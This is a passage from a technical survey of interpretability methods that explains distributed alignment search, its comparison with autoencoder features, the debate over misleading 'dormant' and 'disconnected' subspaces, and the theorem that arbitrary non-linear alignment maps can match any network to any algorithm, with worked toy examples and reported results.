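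Comparing DAS with masked neurons gives the best evidence on whether variables line up with neurons, because both methods learn from the results of swaps. Allowing the axes to rotate, as DAS does, helps on most of these variables, though not always by much. Some of the difference in either direction could be due to the number of dimensions swapped, because a mask can select any number of neurons, whereas the experimenter fixes the dimension for DAS.

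Neurons and autoencoder features can also be compared directly, because neither was built for these variables and the same kind of mask was used to select from both. The public autoencoders for Llama and Gemma did not provide better units for these tasks than neurons did, and MIB reached the same conclusion.

### What the 2025 shared task added

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, invited researchers to improve on MIB's scores. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes both. One passes the rotated coordinates through a small neural network during training. The other applies only a tanh function, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1.

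| Variable in Llama-3.1-8B | DAS | With tanh only | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Position, colour questions | 91 | not submitted | 94 |
| Carry | 65 | 65 | not submitted |

The gains are large for city attributes, small for the position and absent for the carry. The tanh version does as well as the small network on city attributes, so the improvement there doesn't seem to depend on the network's extra capacity.

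Arad and colleagues say the small network operates only during training. If the final swap is an ordinary subspace swap, the higher scores mean that standard DAS had missed better subspaces. But Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for further controls. The entry had no results for these attributes in Gemma, and nobody submitted an improved way to use autoencoder features, so the shared task doesn't show whether those features could score as high with a better method.

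These are still the highest scores for the city attributes in Llama. For the position in science questions, PSI now has the best score, 92%, compared with 84% for the published DAS run. PSI did no better than DAS in the one test where both got the same amount of training, so MIB's DAS scores probably understate what the method can achieve.

### Features that nobody asked for

MIB's causal-variable tests all measure how well a swap matches a variable chosen in advance. DAS builds its subspace for that variable, using the same kind of swaps that later determine its score. An autoencoder learns one list of features for all purposes, and the mask can only choose from that list. If the model's record of "fourth option" is spread over dozens of features, or is missing from the list, no mask will give a clean swap. DAS should therefore score higher on these tests, but that doesn't mean autoencoder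 features are useless for other work.

Autoencoders are also at a disadvantage in a swapping test because they rebuild the activations with some error, whereas a rotation is exactly reversible. *RAVEL* notes that a larger error makes the method less faithful to the model. Putting the rebuilt vector back may change the network's answer even when the swap has altered no features. This could lower both the cause and isolate scores for reasons unrelated to how well the features match the variable.

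The methods also differ in training time. RAVEL trained one autoencoder per entity type and used it for all of that type's attributes. The autoencoder had 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 neurons, and one pass through 100,000 stored activations took about 100 seconds. DAS had to learn a separate subspace for each attribute, and training a 128-dimensional subspace took about 50 seconds per 1,000 swaps.

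The benchmarks don't measure whether a method can discover a variable. DAS needs a researcher to propose one first, and a researcher who thinks only of position will not search for the pointer that a model uses to look up a word. An autoencoder learns its features without such a proposal, and inspecting the inputs that activate a feature may suggest a variable missing from the program. The researcher can then add that variable, test the feature by swapping it, and run DAS at the same place to see whether a learned subspace fits the new program better.

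## Can swapping a subspace work although the network does not use it?

DAS chooses a subspace because swapping it changes the output as the program predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) object in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed even if the network never uses that subspace to carry the variable on ordinary inputs.

For a swap along one direction to change the output, the base and the source must have different coordinates along that direction, and moving the activations along it must affect the later layers. A direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts:

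- The *disconnected* part differs between the inputs, but the later layers ignore it.
- The *dormant* part has the same value on every ordinary input, but would change the output if it moved.

### A perfect score on an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a single number x. Its three hidden neurons have activations x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron is disconnected because its output weight is zero, and the second is dormant because its activation is always zero.

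Take x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). We swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two neurons equally and leaves out the third. The coordinates along it are 1/√2 and 3/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times the direction to the base gives

(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1),

and the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if x had been 3. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Yet swapping the first neuron alone gives (3, 0, 1), swapping the second alone leaves (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 both times. The third neuron still holds the base's value throughout.

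The swap works because it measures a difference in the first neuron and then spreads the change over both neurons. For a direction (cos α, sin α, 0), the output changes by

2 · cos α · sin α · (x_source − x_base) = sin 2α · (x_source − x_base).

This is zero for either neuron alone and reaches the full difference at 45°. A gradient descent search that rewards correct outputs after swaps can therefore find the equal mixture of the two neurons, even though neither neuron carries x to the output.

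### Experiments on GPT-2

This can happen in many places in a transformer, because each layer contains a small feed-forward network called an MLP. The MLP computes hidden activations from the vector at a token position, multiplies them by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

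Makelov and colleagues looked for GPT-2's representation of the repeated name's position in the indirect object identification task. In the published circuit, the subject-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position to the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seems to contribute little. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped activations along each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, which should make GPT-2 output the repeated name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template not used in training.

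To check for the problem, they split each learned direction v into two parts at right angles,

v = v_null + v_row,

where v_null is the part that the output matrix turns into zero. They then swapped along v_row alone. If the network really uses v, removing the part without effect should make little difference.

GPT-2 normally gives the correct name a higher score than the repeated one. The table shows the average percentage of this gap that each swap removed, and how often GPT-2 then output the repeated name. When a swap removes 100% of the gap, the two names score equally on average.

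| What was swapped | MLP: gap removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: gap removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and swapping all the hidden activations slightly widens the gap. In the residual stream, the effect remains under both checks. The comparison isn't exact, because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 affects at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction there as disconnected if the three main name movers don't read it, which explains why that part still has a small effect.

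They have other evidence that the residual-stream direction is sound. Without using DAS, they had computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, and its cosine similarity with the DAS direction is 0.78. Random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Only the subject-inhibition heads write different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders, as the published circuit predicts.

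To test whether the MLP represents the position in some way that earlier work missed, the experimenters repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, adding the change from each swap to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. Random weights contain nothing GPT-2 learned about names, so the effect requires only that the position reaches the hidden activations and that the output matrix can write it back.

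Using a larger subspace didn't help. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the real MLP removed 62% of the gap and changed 13% of the answers. Splitting each of its directions into its two parts and swapping all 200 resulting directions, so that each part received its own value from the source, reduced the effect to 17% of the gap and 2% of the answers. The corresponding test in the residual stream left the effect almost unchanged.

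The experimenters found a stronger version of the same pattern in factual recall, using the larger model GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For a pair such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in an MLP so that swapping activations along it would change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". These swaps often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP's activations.

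This also helps explain why ROME can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it, as earlier work had found. ROME adds a simple matrix to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention along a single direction closely imitates these edits in layers 20 to 35. They scored the intervention from 0, for no increase in the new answer's probability, to 1, for certainty. Without the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

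They expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. An MLP's output matrix can write to any direction in the residual stream, so the only open question is whether the hidden activations retain the feature. To test this in GPT-2 small, they added or subtracted a random direction at a tenth of the residual vector's length. A classifier recovered the sign from the MLP's hidden activations 99.6% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was ten times smaller. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all earlier results at a token position must pass through, and testing a learned direction in ways other than measuring its effect on the output.

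### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test can also reject a sound explanation, and use the copying network to show it. Its third neuron is the obvious place for x, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. The output weights are (0, 2, 1). The direction splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which lies along these weights, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output. Using only the first part in the swap formula keeps 20% of the effect, so with our base of 1 and source of 3, the output is 1.4 instead of 3.

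However, (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, and the swap formula requires directions of length 1. Makelov and colleagues swap the subspace that the remaining part spans, which amounts to rescaling it. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but working through the example shows that it removes the loss:

| Direction | Full swap | Part along the output weights, not rescaled | Same part, rescaled to length 1 |
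|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| First two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

Neither version of the test distinguishes the sound direction from the misleading one. Without rescaling, the sound direction does worse, and with rescaling, both pass. Because the network has only one output, the rescaled part always lies along the output weights, and swapping it always produces the source input's answer. The example therefore shows that the test can be uninformative, but not that the rescaled version rejects sound directions in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

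The reply also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on this calculation. Nothing prevents activations from varying along directions that the later layers ignore, so an accurate description of how a network represents a variable may include such directions. In the copying network, for example, ordinary activations vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first neuron.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the network has more than one correct description. If we use the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), their contributions to the output are

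x − x + x.

Swapping the first term gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Under this description, the first term is a real copy of x whose effect another copy normally cancels.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network allows both descriptions. They think cancelling copies are unlikely in GPT-2, because the effect also appears with random weights and because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. The signal that GPT-2 uses also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. A change of axes that made the MLP direction look like the real variable would have to mix activations from the MLP and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs.

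Wu and colleagues' reply also criticizes the experiments. GPT-2 completes about 92% of the sentences correctly, so they regard an IIA of 4.2% in the MLP as a failure to find the variable. They object to measuring success by the gap between the two names' scores. A swap that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 and raises the other name's by the same amount removes about half of the gap but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues chose this measure because several components contribute to the position signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

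When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with 200 training pairs and a new template for testing, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree on the main measurements.

A more serious weakness of the factual recall experiment is that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model give one particular answer. The matching program just returns the source's answer, and the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on different ones.

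Makelov and colleagues have proved that a direction can have a perfect IIA even if the network, under its most natural description, doesn't use it. They have also shown a weaker form of the effect in GPT-2, but they haven't found a direction in a trained language model that has a high IIA on varied inputs and fails their test. Wu and colleagues have shown that a direction shouldn't be rejected just because part of it has no effect, and that IIA would already have ruled out the direction in GPT-2's MLP. A high IIA doesn't rule out the problem in general, though, since the copying network is a counterexample. The disagreement is also narrower than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is a co-author of both the reply by Wu and colleagues and the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

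### Activations that no input produces

A dormant direction has the same value on every ordinary input, so a swap that moves the activations along it creates a state the network never reaches by itself, such as (2, 1, 1) in the copying network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common these states are and when they undermine a conclusion.

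Simple geometry suggests that swaps that produce activations outside the ordinary range are very common. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If the source is (r, 0) and the base is (0, r), copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest ordinary activation. The paper proves that if the ordinary activations form a convex region, every swap of coordinates stays inside it only when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

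The experimenters also measured the effect in language models by comparing ordinary activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS in the price task from *Interpretability at Scale*. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to match the other. The distance was larger for all three methods than between two sets of ordinary activations. This doesn't invalidate the methods, because leaving the natural range may have no consequences.

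A swap can produce an activation that ordinary inputs don't, but this is harmless if, for example, the later layers ignore the difference. A new combination of values can also leave the output unaffected. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a variable b, but the size of b tends to rise with another variable a. Copying a small positive b into a base input with a large a creates a pair of values that never normally occurs together, yet the output is the same as for a large positive b. The swap still correctly locates b. But a claim about the intermediate steps could be wrong even if the final output is right, so whether the unusual activation is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

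The harmful cases involve pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In one constructed network, four activations h1 to h4 feed into three units:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers "A" if the sum of u1, u2 and u3 is positive and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A produce either (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u1, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u2. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three units. No ordinary input activates u3.

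Suppose we try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u1 and u2 are zero and u3 is 0.5. The answer changes to "A", but only through u3, which is never active on ordinary inputs. If we move this vector to the nearest mixture of real class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum falls to zero and the answer returns to "B". The intervention therefore reveals little about how the network normally recognises class A.

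A swap of this kind can also have effects that the experiment misses. The paper extends the network with a third answer, "C", whose score is u3 plus a signal from the context, minus 1. The altered vector still gives "A" when the signal is 0, but it gives "C" when the signal is 0.8, although no ordinary input gives "C" at that signal. An investigator who tested only a signal of 0 would report a success. No experiment can cover every context, which is one reason to test learned subspaces on unfamiliar inputs.

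### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

The paper's remedy is an extra penalty during the training of DAS. After each swap, the high-level model specifies the value that every variable should have. The investigator collects ordinary inputs on which the variables have those values and averages their activations to get a target. In hierarchical equality, if the swap makes B1 false and leaves B2 true, the target comes from inputs in which only the second pair matches. The penalty is

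½ ‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is lowest when the swapped activations equal the target. The investigator adds it to the usual loss with an adjustable weight.

For example, in the copying network with x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, the target is (3, 0, 3). Swapping the misleading direction gives (2, 1, 1), which is a squared distance of 6 from the target. Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 3), at a squared distance of 4. Swapping the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 gives exactly (3, 0, 3) and the correct output. The penalty therefore favours the direction along which ordinary activations vary, even though this direction includes the disconnected first neuron.

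In the price task, a small weight on the penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. Because prices vary continuously, few existing inputs had the required combination of values, so the experimenters had to generate a target input for each swap.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only within the subspaces of the variables, using artificial activations. Ten classes formed a two-by-five grid in two dimensions, with 16 more dimensions of noise, and a small network learned to classify them. An alignment trained on the network's outputs had an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two meaningful dimensions and an IIA of 99.7%. Training on the penalty alone reduced the distance to 0.007, with an IIA of 99.9%. Staying closer to the natural range barely changed the IIA on this test.

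The penalty mattered more when the experimenters trained an alignment on a tightly spaced group of four classes and tested it on a widely spaced group, or the reverse. It then gave a higher IIA than training on outputs. Across 30 alignments, IIA on the other group was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the training distance, which accounted for 73% of the variation. These alignments came from only three kinds of training, so other differences between the kinds may explain part of the relationship.

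The penalty shrinks every departure from the natural range, harmful or not, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The paper therefore suggests checking which units become active after a swap. It also suggests isolating the part of a swapped vector that lies outside the local range of ordinary activations and adding it to many other ordinary vectors. If the output changes for any of them, the departure could be harmful. If the output never changes, the departure is harmless in the contexts tested, but it could still affect the output in others.

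## If the map may be non-linear, can any network be matched to any algorithm?

DAS re-describes a layer by rotating its axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Any invertible function will do, as long as it gives each variable coordinates of its own. This function is called the alignment map, written φ. The swap has the same form as in DAS, with φ in place of the rotation:

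h_new = φ⁻¹( (I − P) φ(h_base) + P φ(h_source) ),

where P again selects the variable's coordinates.

A non-linear φ can isolate variables that no rotation can, such as the tokens that small recurrent networks store at different magnitudes. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%.

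### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never completely loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the network prefer that answer to all others. It doesn't matter whether any input produces that vector.
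4. The network is large enough for the program. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the program's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, there is an alignment map for which every interchange intervention gives the result the program predicts. This includes swaps of several variables at once and swaps whose copied values come from runs that already contain a swap.

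The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For a layer that holds one variable, it works roughly as follows.

1. The inputs can be listed, so the activation vectors they produce can be listed too. There are far more real numbers than entries in such a list, so φ can give every vector a different number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input.
2. After a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the remaining coordinates identify the base. Together they determine the program's answer.
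3. No input produces this combination by itself, so we can still choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. We choose an activation vector that makes the network give the program's answer. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Tiny changes to that vector don't change the answer, so there are enough such vectors for every combination to get its own.
4. We extend φ to the rest of the space so that it is invertible everywhere, and move on to the next layer. The neuron left over in each layer carries the values of earlier variables forward.

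For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let φ give input n the coordinates (n, n), and let the first coordinate represent the variable. Copying that coordinate from input 12 into input 5 gives (12, 5). If the program outputs "true" for this swap, φ⁻¹ maps (12, 5) to an activation vector that makes the network output "true". The map is a lookup table that already contains the program's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

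The fifth assumption matters less than it seems. Copying an input's coordinates into itself returns the original activations, so the network's own output must already be right. For any two different inputs, the answer comes from the table. The same construction would therefore give a network that is always wrong a nearly perfect IIA on a large set of inputs.

The second assumption is essential. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) produce the same first hidden layer, because its neurons record only differences within each pair. A different program could store the first object in a variable, A1, and do all the comparing afterwards. With (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base, copying A1 from the first input leaves this program's answer at "false", while copying it from the second changes the answer to "true". The network receives identical activations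 from both sources, so no map for this layer, however complex, can produce both answers.

Trained networks may rarely discard this much information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited-precision activations almost certainly satisfies the second assumption. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small network trained on hierarchical equality and found that no two produced the same activations.

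### How a reversible network serves as a map

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test this, the experimenters needed a flexible function that they could train by gradient descent and also run backwards. They used a reversible network. In the standard design, each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b)
b′ = b + G(a′),

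where F and G are small ordinary networks. To undo the layer, we compute b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). F and G don't have to be invertible. If F squares its input and G takes the absolute value, then (1, 2) becomes a′ = 1 + 4 = 5 and b′ = 2 + 5 = 7. Going back, b = 7 − 5 = 2 and a = 5 − 4 = 1. Stacking layers, or enlarging F and G, makes the map more complex.

The training is otherwise the same as in DAS.

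### Equality with a more powerful map

Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on hierarchical equality, with a network of three 16-neuron layers and the same three programs. They compared sets of neurons, rotations and a ten-layer reversible network as the map. They trained each rotation and reversible network on 1,280,000 swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones.

With rotations, the programs that store one or both equality relations again fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, so an investigator would conclude that the equality relations are available early and become hard to reach later. With the reversible network, both programs fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the investigator would see no difference between layers.

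The most complex maps also scored over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. As training went on, simpler maps caught up.

For the program that copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although a perfect map exists according to the theorem. The reversible network's IIA never exceeded 55% even on the training swaps. When the experimenters cut the training set from a million swaps to 1,000, the network could memorise them, scoring over 99%. They conclude that it was too small for the map that the theorem describes.

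Measurements of the activations suggest why this map is so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equality relations were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. In the raw inputs, the two distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The trained network squeezes together inputs that differ only in details the task doesn't require. Information about the first object survives in these minute differences, but a map has to magnify them to recover it.

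Geiger, Harding and Icard take the failure to learn such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. This is fair for the program that copies the first object. But for the other two programs, reversible networks learned maps that worked on new swaps, so ordinary training can find contrived maps.

### Networks trained to follow a known program

High scores in an ordinary trained network could mean that the non-linear map has found something real. A further experiment removes this doubt by using networks whose program the experimenters chose. The task compares three pairs of objects. Writing P, Q and R for whether each pair matches, the answer is

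(P and Q) or (Q and R),

which is logically the same as Q and (P or R). One program stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other stores "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build each program in turn into the second layer of a network, and then tested both programs on both networks. The table shows approximate scores for that layer.

| Program trained into the network | That program, rotation | Other program, rotation | Either program, reversible network |
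|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Rotations identify the right program both times, while the reversible network does not distinguish the two programs. This is the clearest evidence that a near-perfect score with a powerful map reveals little about which program a network follows. It is weaker evidence that rotations are right in general, because the training had placed the variables on separate neurons, where a rotation is bound to find them. If the training had encoded the variables non-linearly, rotations might have missed the correct program.

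### Language models that can't do the task

For indirect object identification, the program has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The program answers with the other name. The experimenters tested it on four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, by swapping half of the coordinates in a middle layer.

Of the four model sizes, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, the program fitted all four perfectly when their weights were still random. The two smallest scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

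They also followed the largest model through training. It began to do the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later in training. The score for rotations rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

These scores are for new sentences, so the maps had not just memorised the training swaps. The names had all appeared in training, though, and the next section covers tests with new names. A map that scores perfectly on a random model must itself compute the order of the names from what remains of the sentence in the activations, then change the activations so that the model outputs the right name.

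A low score with a non-linear map can also be misleading. For one random model, the map's training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps, then suddenly dropped, so the search would have failed if it had stopped earlier. When the experimenters repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, they found no good map for one version that had learned the task. They attribute this to the training of the map.

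### The dilemma

An investigator who allows only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but allowing any map makes it possible to match the network to almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its score.

Researchers who used probes faced the same choice, since a flexible probe may compute the property itself. They proposed several remedies:

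- testing how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels, as CausalGym later did for DAS;
- reporting the accuracy that probes reach at each level of complexity;
- counting the bits needed to describe the property's values with the help of the probe, so that a complicated probe pays for its complexity;
- training probes without labels.

None of these settled the debate. Interventions were supposed to avoid the problem, but the theorem shows that they do so only if the map is restricted in some way.

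Sutter and colleagues advise investigators to use linear maps when they have reason to think that a feature is linear, and otherwise to study the trade-off between complexity and accuracy case by case. They lean towards linear representations because, on the largest Pythia model, the score for rotations followed the model's ability. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

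The random models provide one check. If a type of map scores 100% on a model that has learned nothing, the same score on the trained model is no evidence of what training produced. The eight-layer map fails this check and rotations pass it. But the check can only exclude maps that are too powerful, and doesn't identify the right one among the rest.

### An old argument about rocks and programs

Philosophers met an earlier version of this problem when they tried to define computation. On an early account, a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its states to the program's states makes the transitions agree. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, s1 to s4. If we label s1 and s3 as A, and s2 and s4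 as B, the rock counts as running the program on this account.

A program's state usually has several components. David Chalmers replied that each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and that the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. A list of labels for the states a rock happens to pass through doesn't meet this standard.

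The alignments in the theorem do meet that requirement, at least for values that real inputs can produce. Each variable has its own coordinates, and the network responds correctly to every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. It is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task. It doesn't imply that a rock is a computer, but it does make the choice among programs that give the same answers trivial.

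They nevertheless accept that if every invertible re-description is permitted, a network implements every program the theorem covers. On their account, a network implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted re-description. They consider this a reasonable minimal notion of implementation because someone who had the map could still set any variable of the program, leave the others alone, and get the predicted answer.

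Their example is the circuit for hierarchical equality that records whether the first pair matches but never uses the record. Call this record D1, and call the variable that holds the whole answer D2. Now re-describe the two variables as

B1 = D1
B2 = whether D1 equals D2.

This loses no information, since D2 can be recovered by checking whether B1 equals B2. D2 is also the output, so in the new variables the circuit computes its output by this same check, which makes it the standard program.

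With two triangles, a square and a circle, D1 is true and D2 is false, which makes B1 true and B2 false. Setting B1 to false while keeping B2 false means setting D1 to false and D2 to true. The output changes to "true", as the standard program predicts. But intervening on B1 is now an elaborate operation on the original circuit, because it fixes D1 and replaces the mechanism of D2 with one that depends only on the last two objects.

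Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really compute the two equalities and compare them. Geiger, Harding and Icard share this intuition but attribute it to what makes an explanation good. They think the circuit implements the standard program, but that citing the program may explain little about the circuit. In their view, a good explanation should help predict what a system does on new inputs and after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

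Others would restrict what counts as implementing an algorithm, for example by allowing only mappings to "natural" properties, or by first determining independently what each part of the system represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such restrictions need a justification other than control, because the contrived mappings already give perfect control.

### Should the map be linear?

Requiring a linear map does exclude the circuit with D1 and D2. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, swapping B1 should lower D2 to 0 when the base has D1 = 1 and D2 = 1 and the source has D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. But a swap along a direction at angle θ to the D1 axis lowers D2 by sin θ · cos θ, which is at most ½. Swapping B1 should also raise D2 to 1 when both are 0 in the base and only D1 is 1 in the source, but this swap too moves D2 by at most ½. No threshold between true and false makes both swaps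 succeed, so no rotation matches this circuit to the standard program.

Another reason to expect linear codes in networks is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a single neuron can read a feature stored along a direction. A feature stored in a more tangled form needs further computation before the network can use it, and a non-linear map may be doing that computation instead of the network. Neuroscientists often use linear maps for similar reasons, although some find them too permissive and others too restrictive.

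However, networks compute non-linear functions, and their intermediate results need not all lie along directions. The magnitude code in small recurrent networks is a clear exception. Other proposed exceptions are less clear. Researchers who trained a GPT model on moves from the board game Othello first reported a non-linear representation of the board, but others later found a linear one. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Sutter and colleagues list this as evidence of non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The second description is the relevant one for DAS, because swapping activations within the plane that contains the circle copies the day.

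Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But most searches have used linear maps, which would miss such a variable or find only part of it. Linearity alone doesn't make an alignment trustworthy either, since the misleading direction in the copying network was linear and had a perfect score.

### Which re-descriptions leave the variables intact

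A map's complexity may be the wrong thing to limit. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask which changes of coordinates preserve an abstraction that already holds. Suppose each variable of a program corresponds to its own block of coordinates, and we re-describe the whole space with an invertible function T. They prove that T preserves every possible abstraction built on those blocks exactly when

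T = σ ∘ D,

where D applies a separate invertible function to each block, and σ only moves coordinates to new positions. We have to keep track of where each block's coordinates went.

The functions inside D can be arbitrarily non-linear. Two alignment maps that differ only by such a D produce the same swaps, because a swap copies each block whole and then undoes D. So the coordinates inside a block, straight or curved, have no more meaning of their own than the axes inside a DAS subspace.

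Mixing blocks causes the trouble. For example, two binary variables x1 and x2, each its own block, can be re-described as y1 = x1 ⊕ x2, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they are the same, and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying the current value of y2 into y1 instead of fixing a coordinate at a constant, and recovering x1 requires both y1 and y2. The re-description of D1 and D2 mixes two variables in the same way.

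A particular abstraction can still hold under a re-description that mixes blocks. Suppose the blocks are {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, and the program uses only x1 ⊕ x2 and x3 ⊕ x4. Replacing x1 with x1 ⊕ x3 and x2 with x2 ⊕ x3 mixes the blocks but leaves x1 ⊕ x2 unchanged, because the two copies of x3 cancel. The theorem concerns re-descriptions that are safe for every program, so it doesn't rule this one out for a program that uses only those two XORs.

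Zaghw and colleagues developed the result for block-identifiable methods, which, under suitable assumptions, recover each block as a whole but not its internal coordinates or the order of the blocks. The theorem implies that this ambiguity is harmless as long as investigators intervene on whole blocks. The theorem doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it takes the original blocks as given. The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues also produces blocks that support a perfect abstraction, and changing coordinates within those blocks would preserve that abstraction too.

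## Does a learned subspace keep working on inputs unlike those it was learned from?

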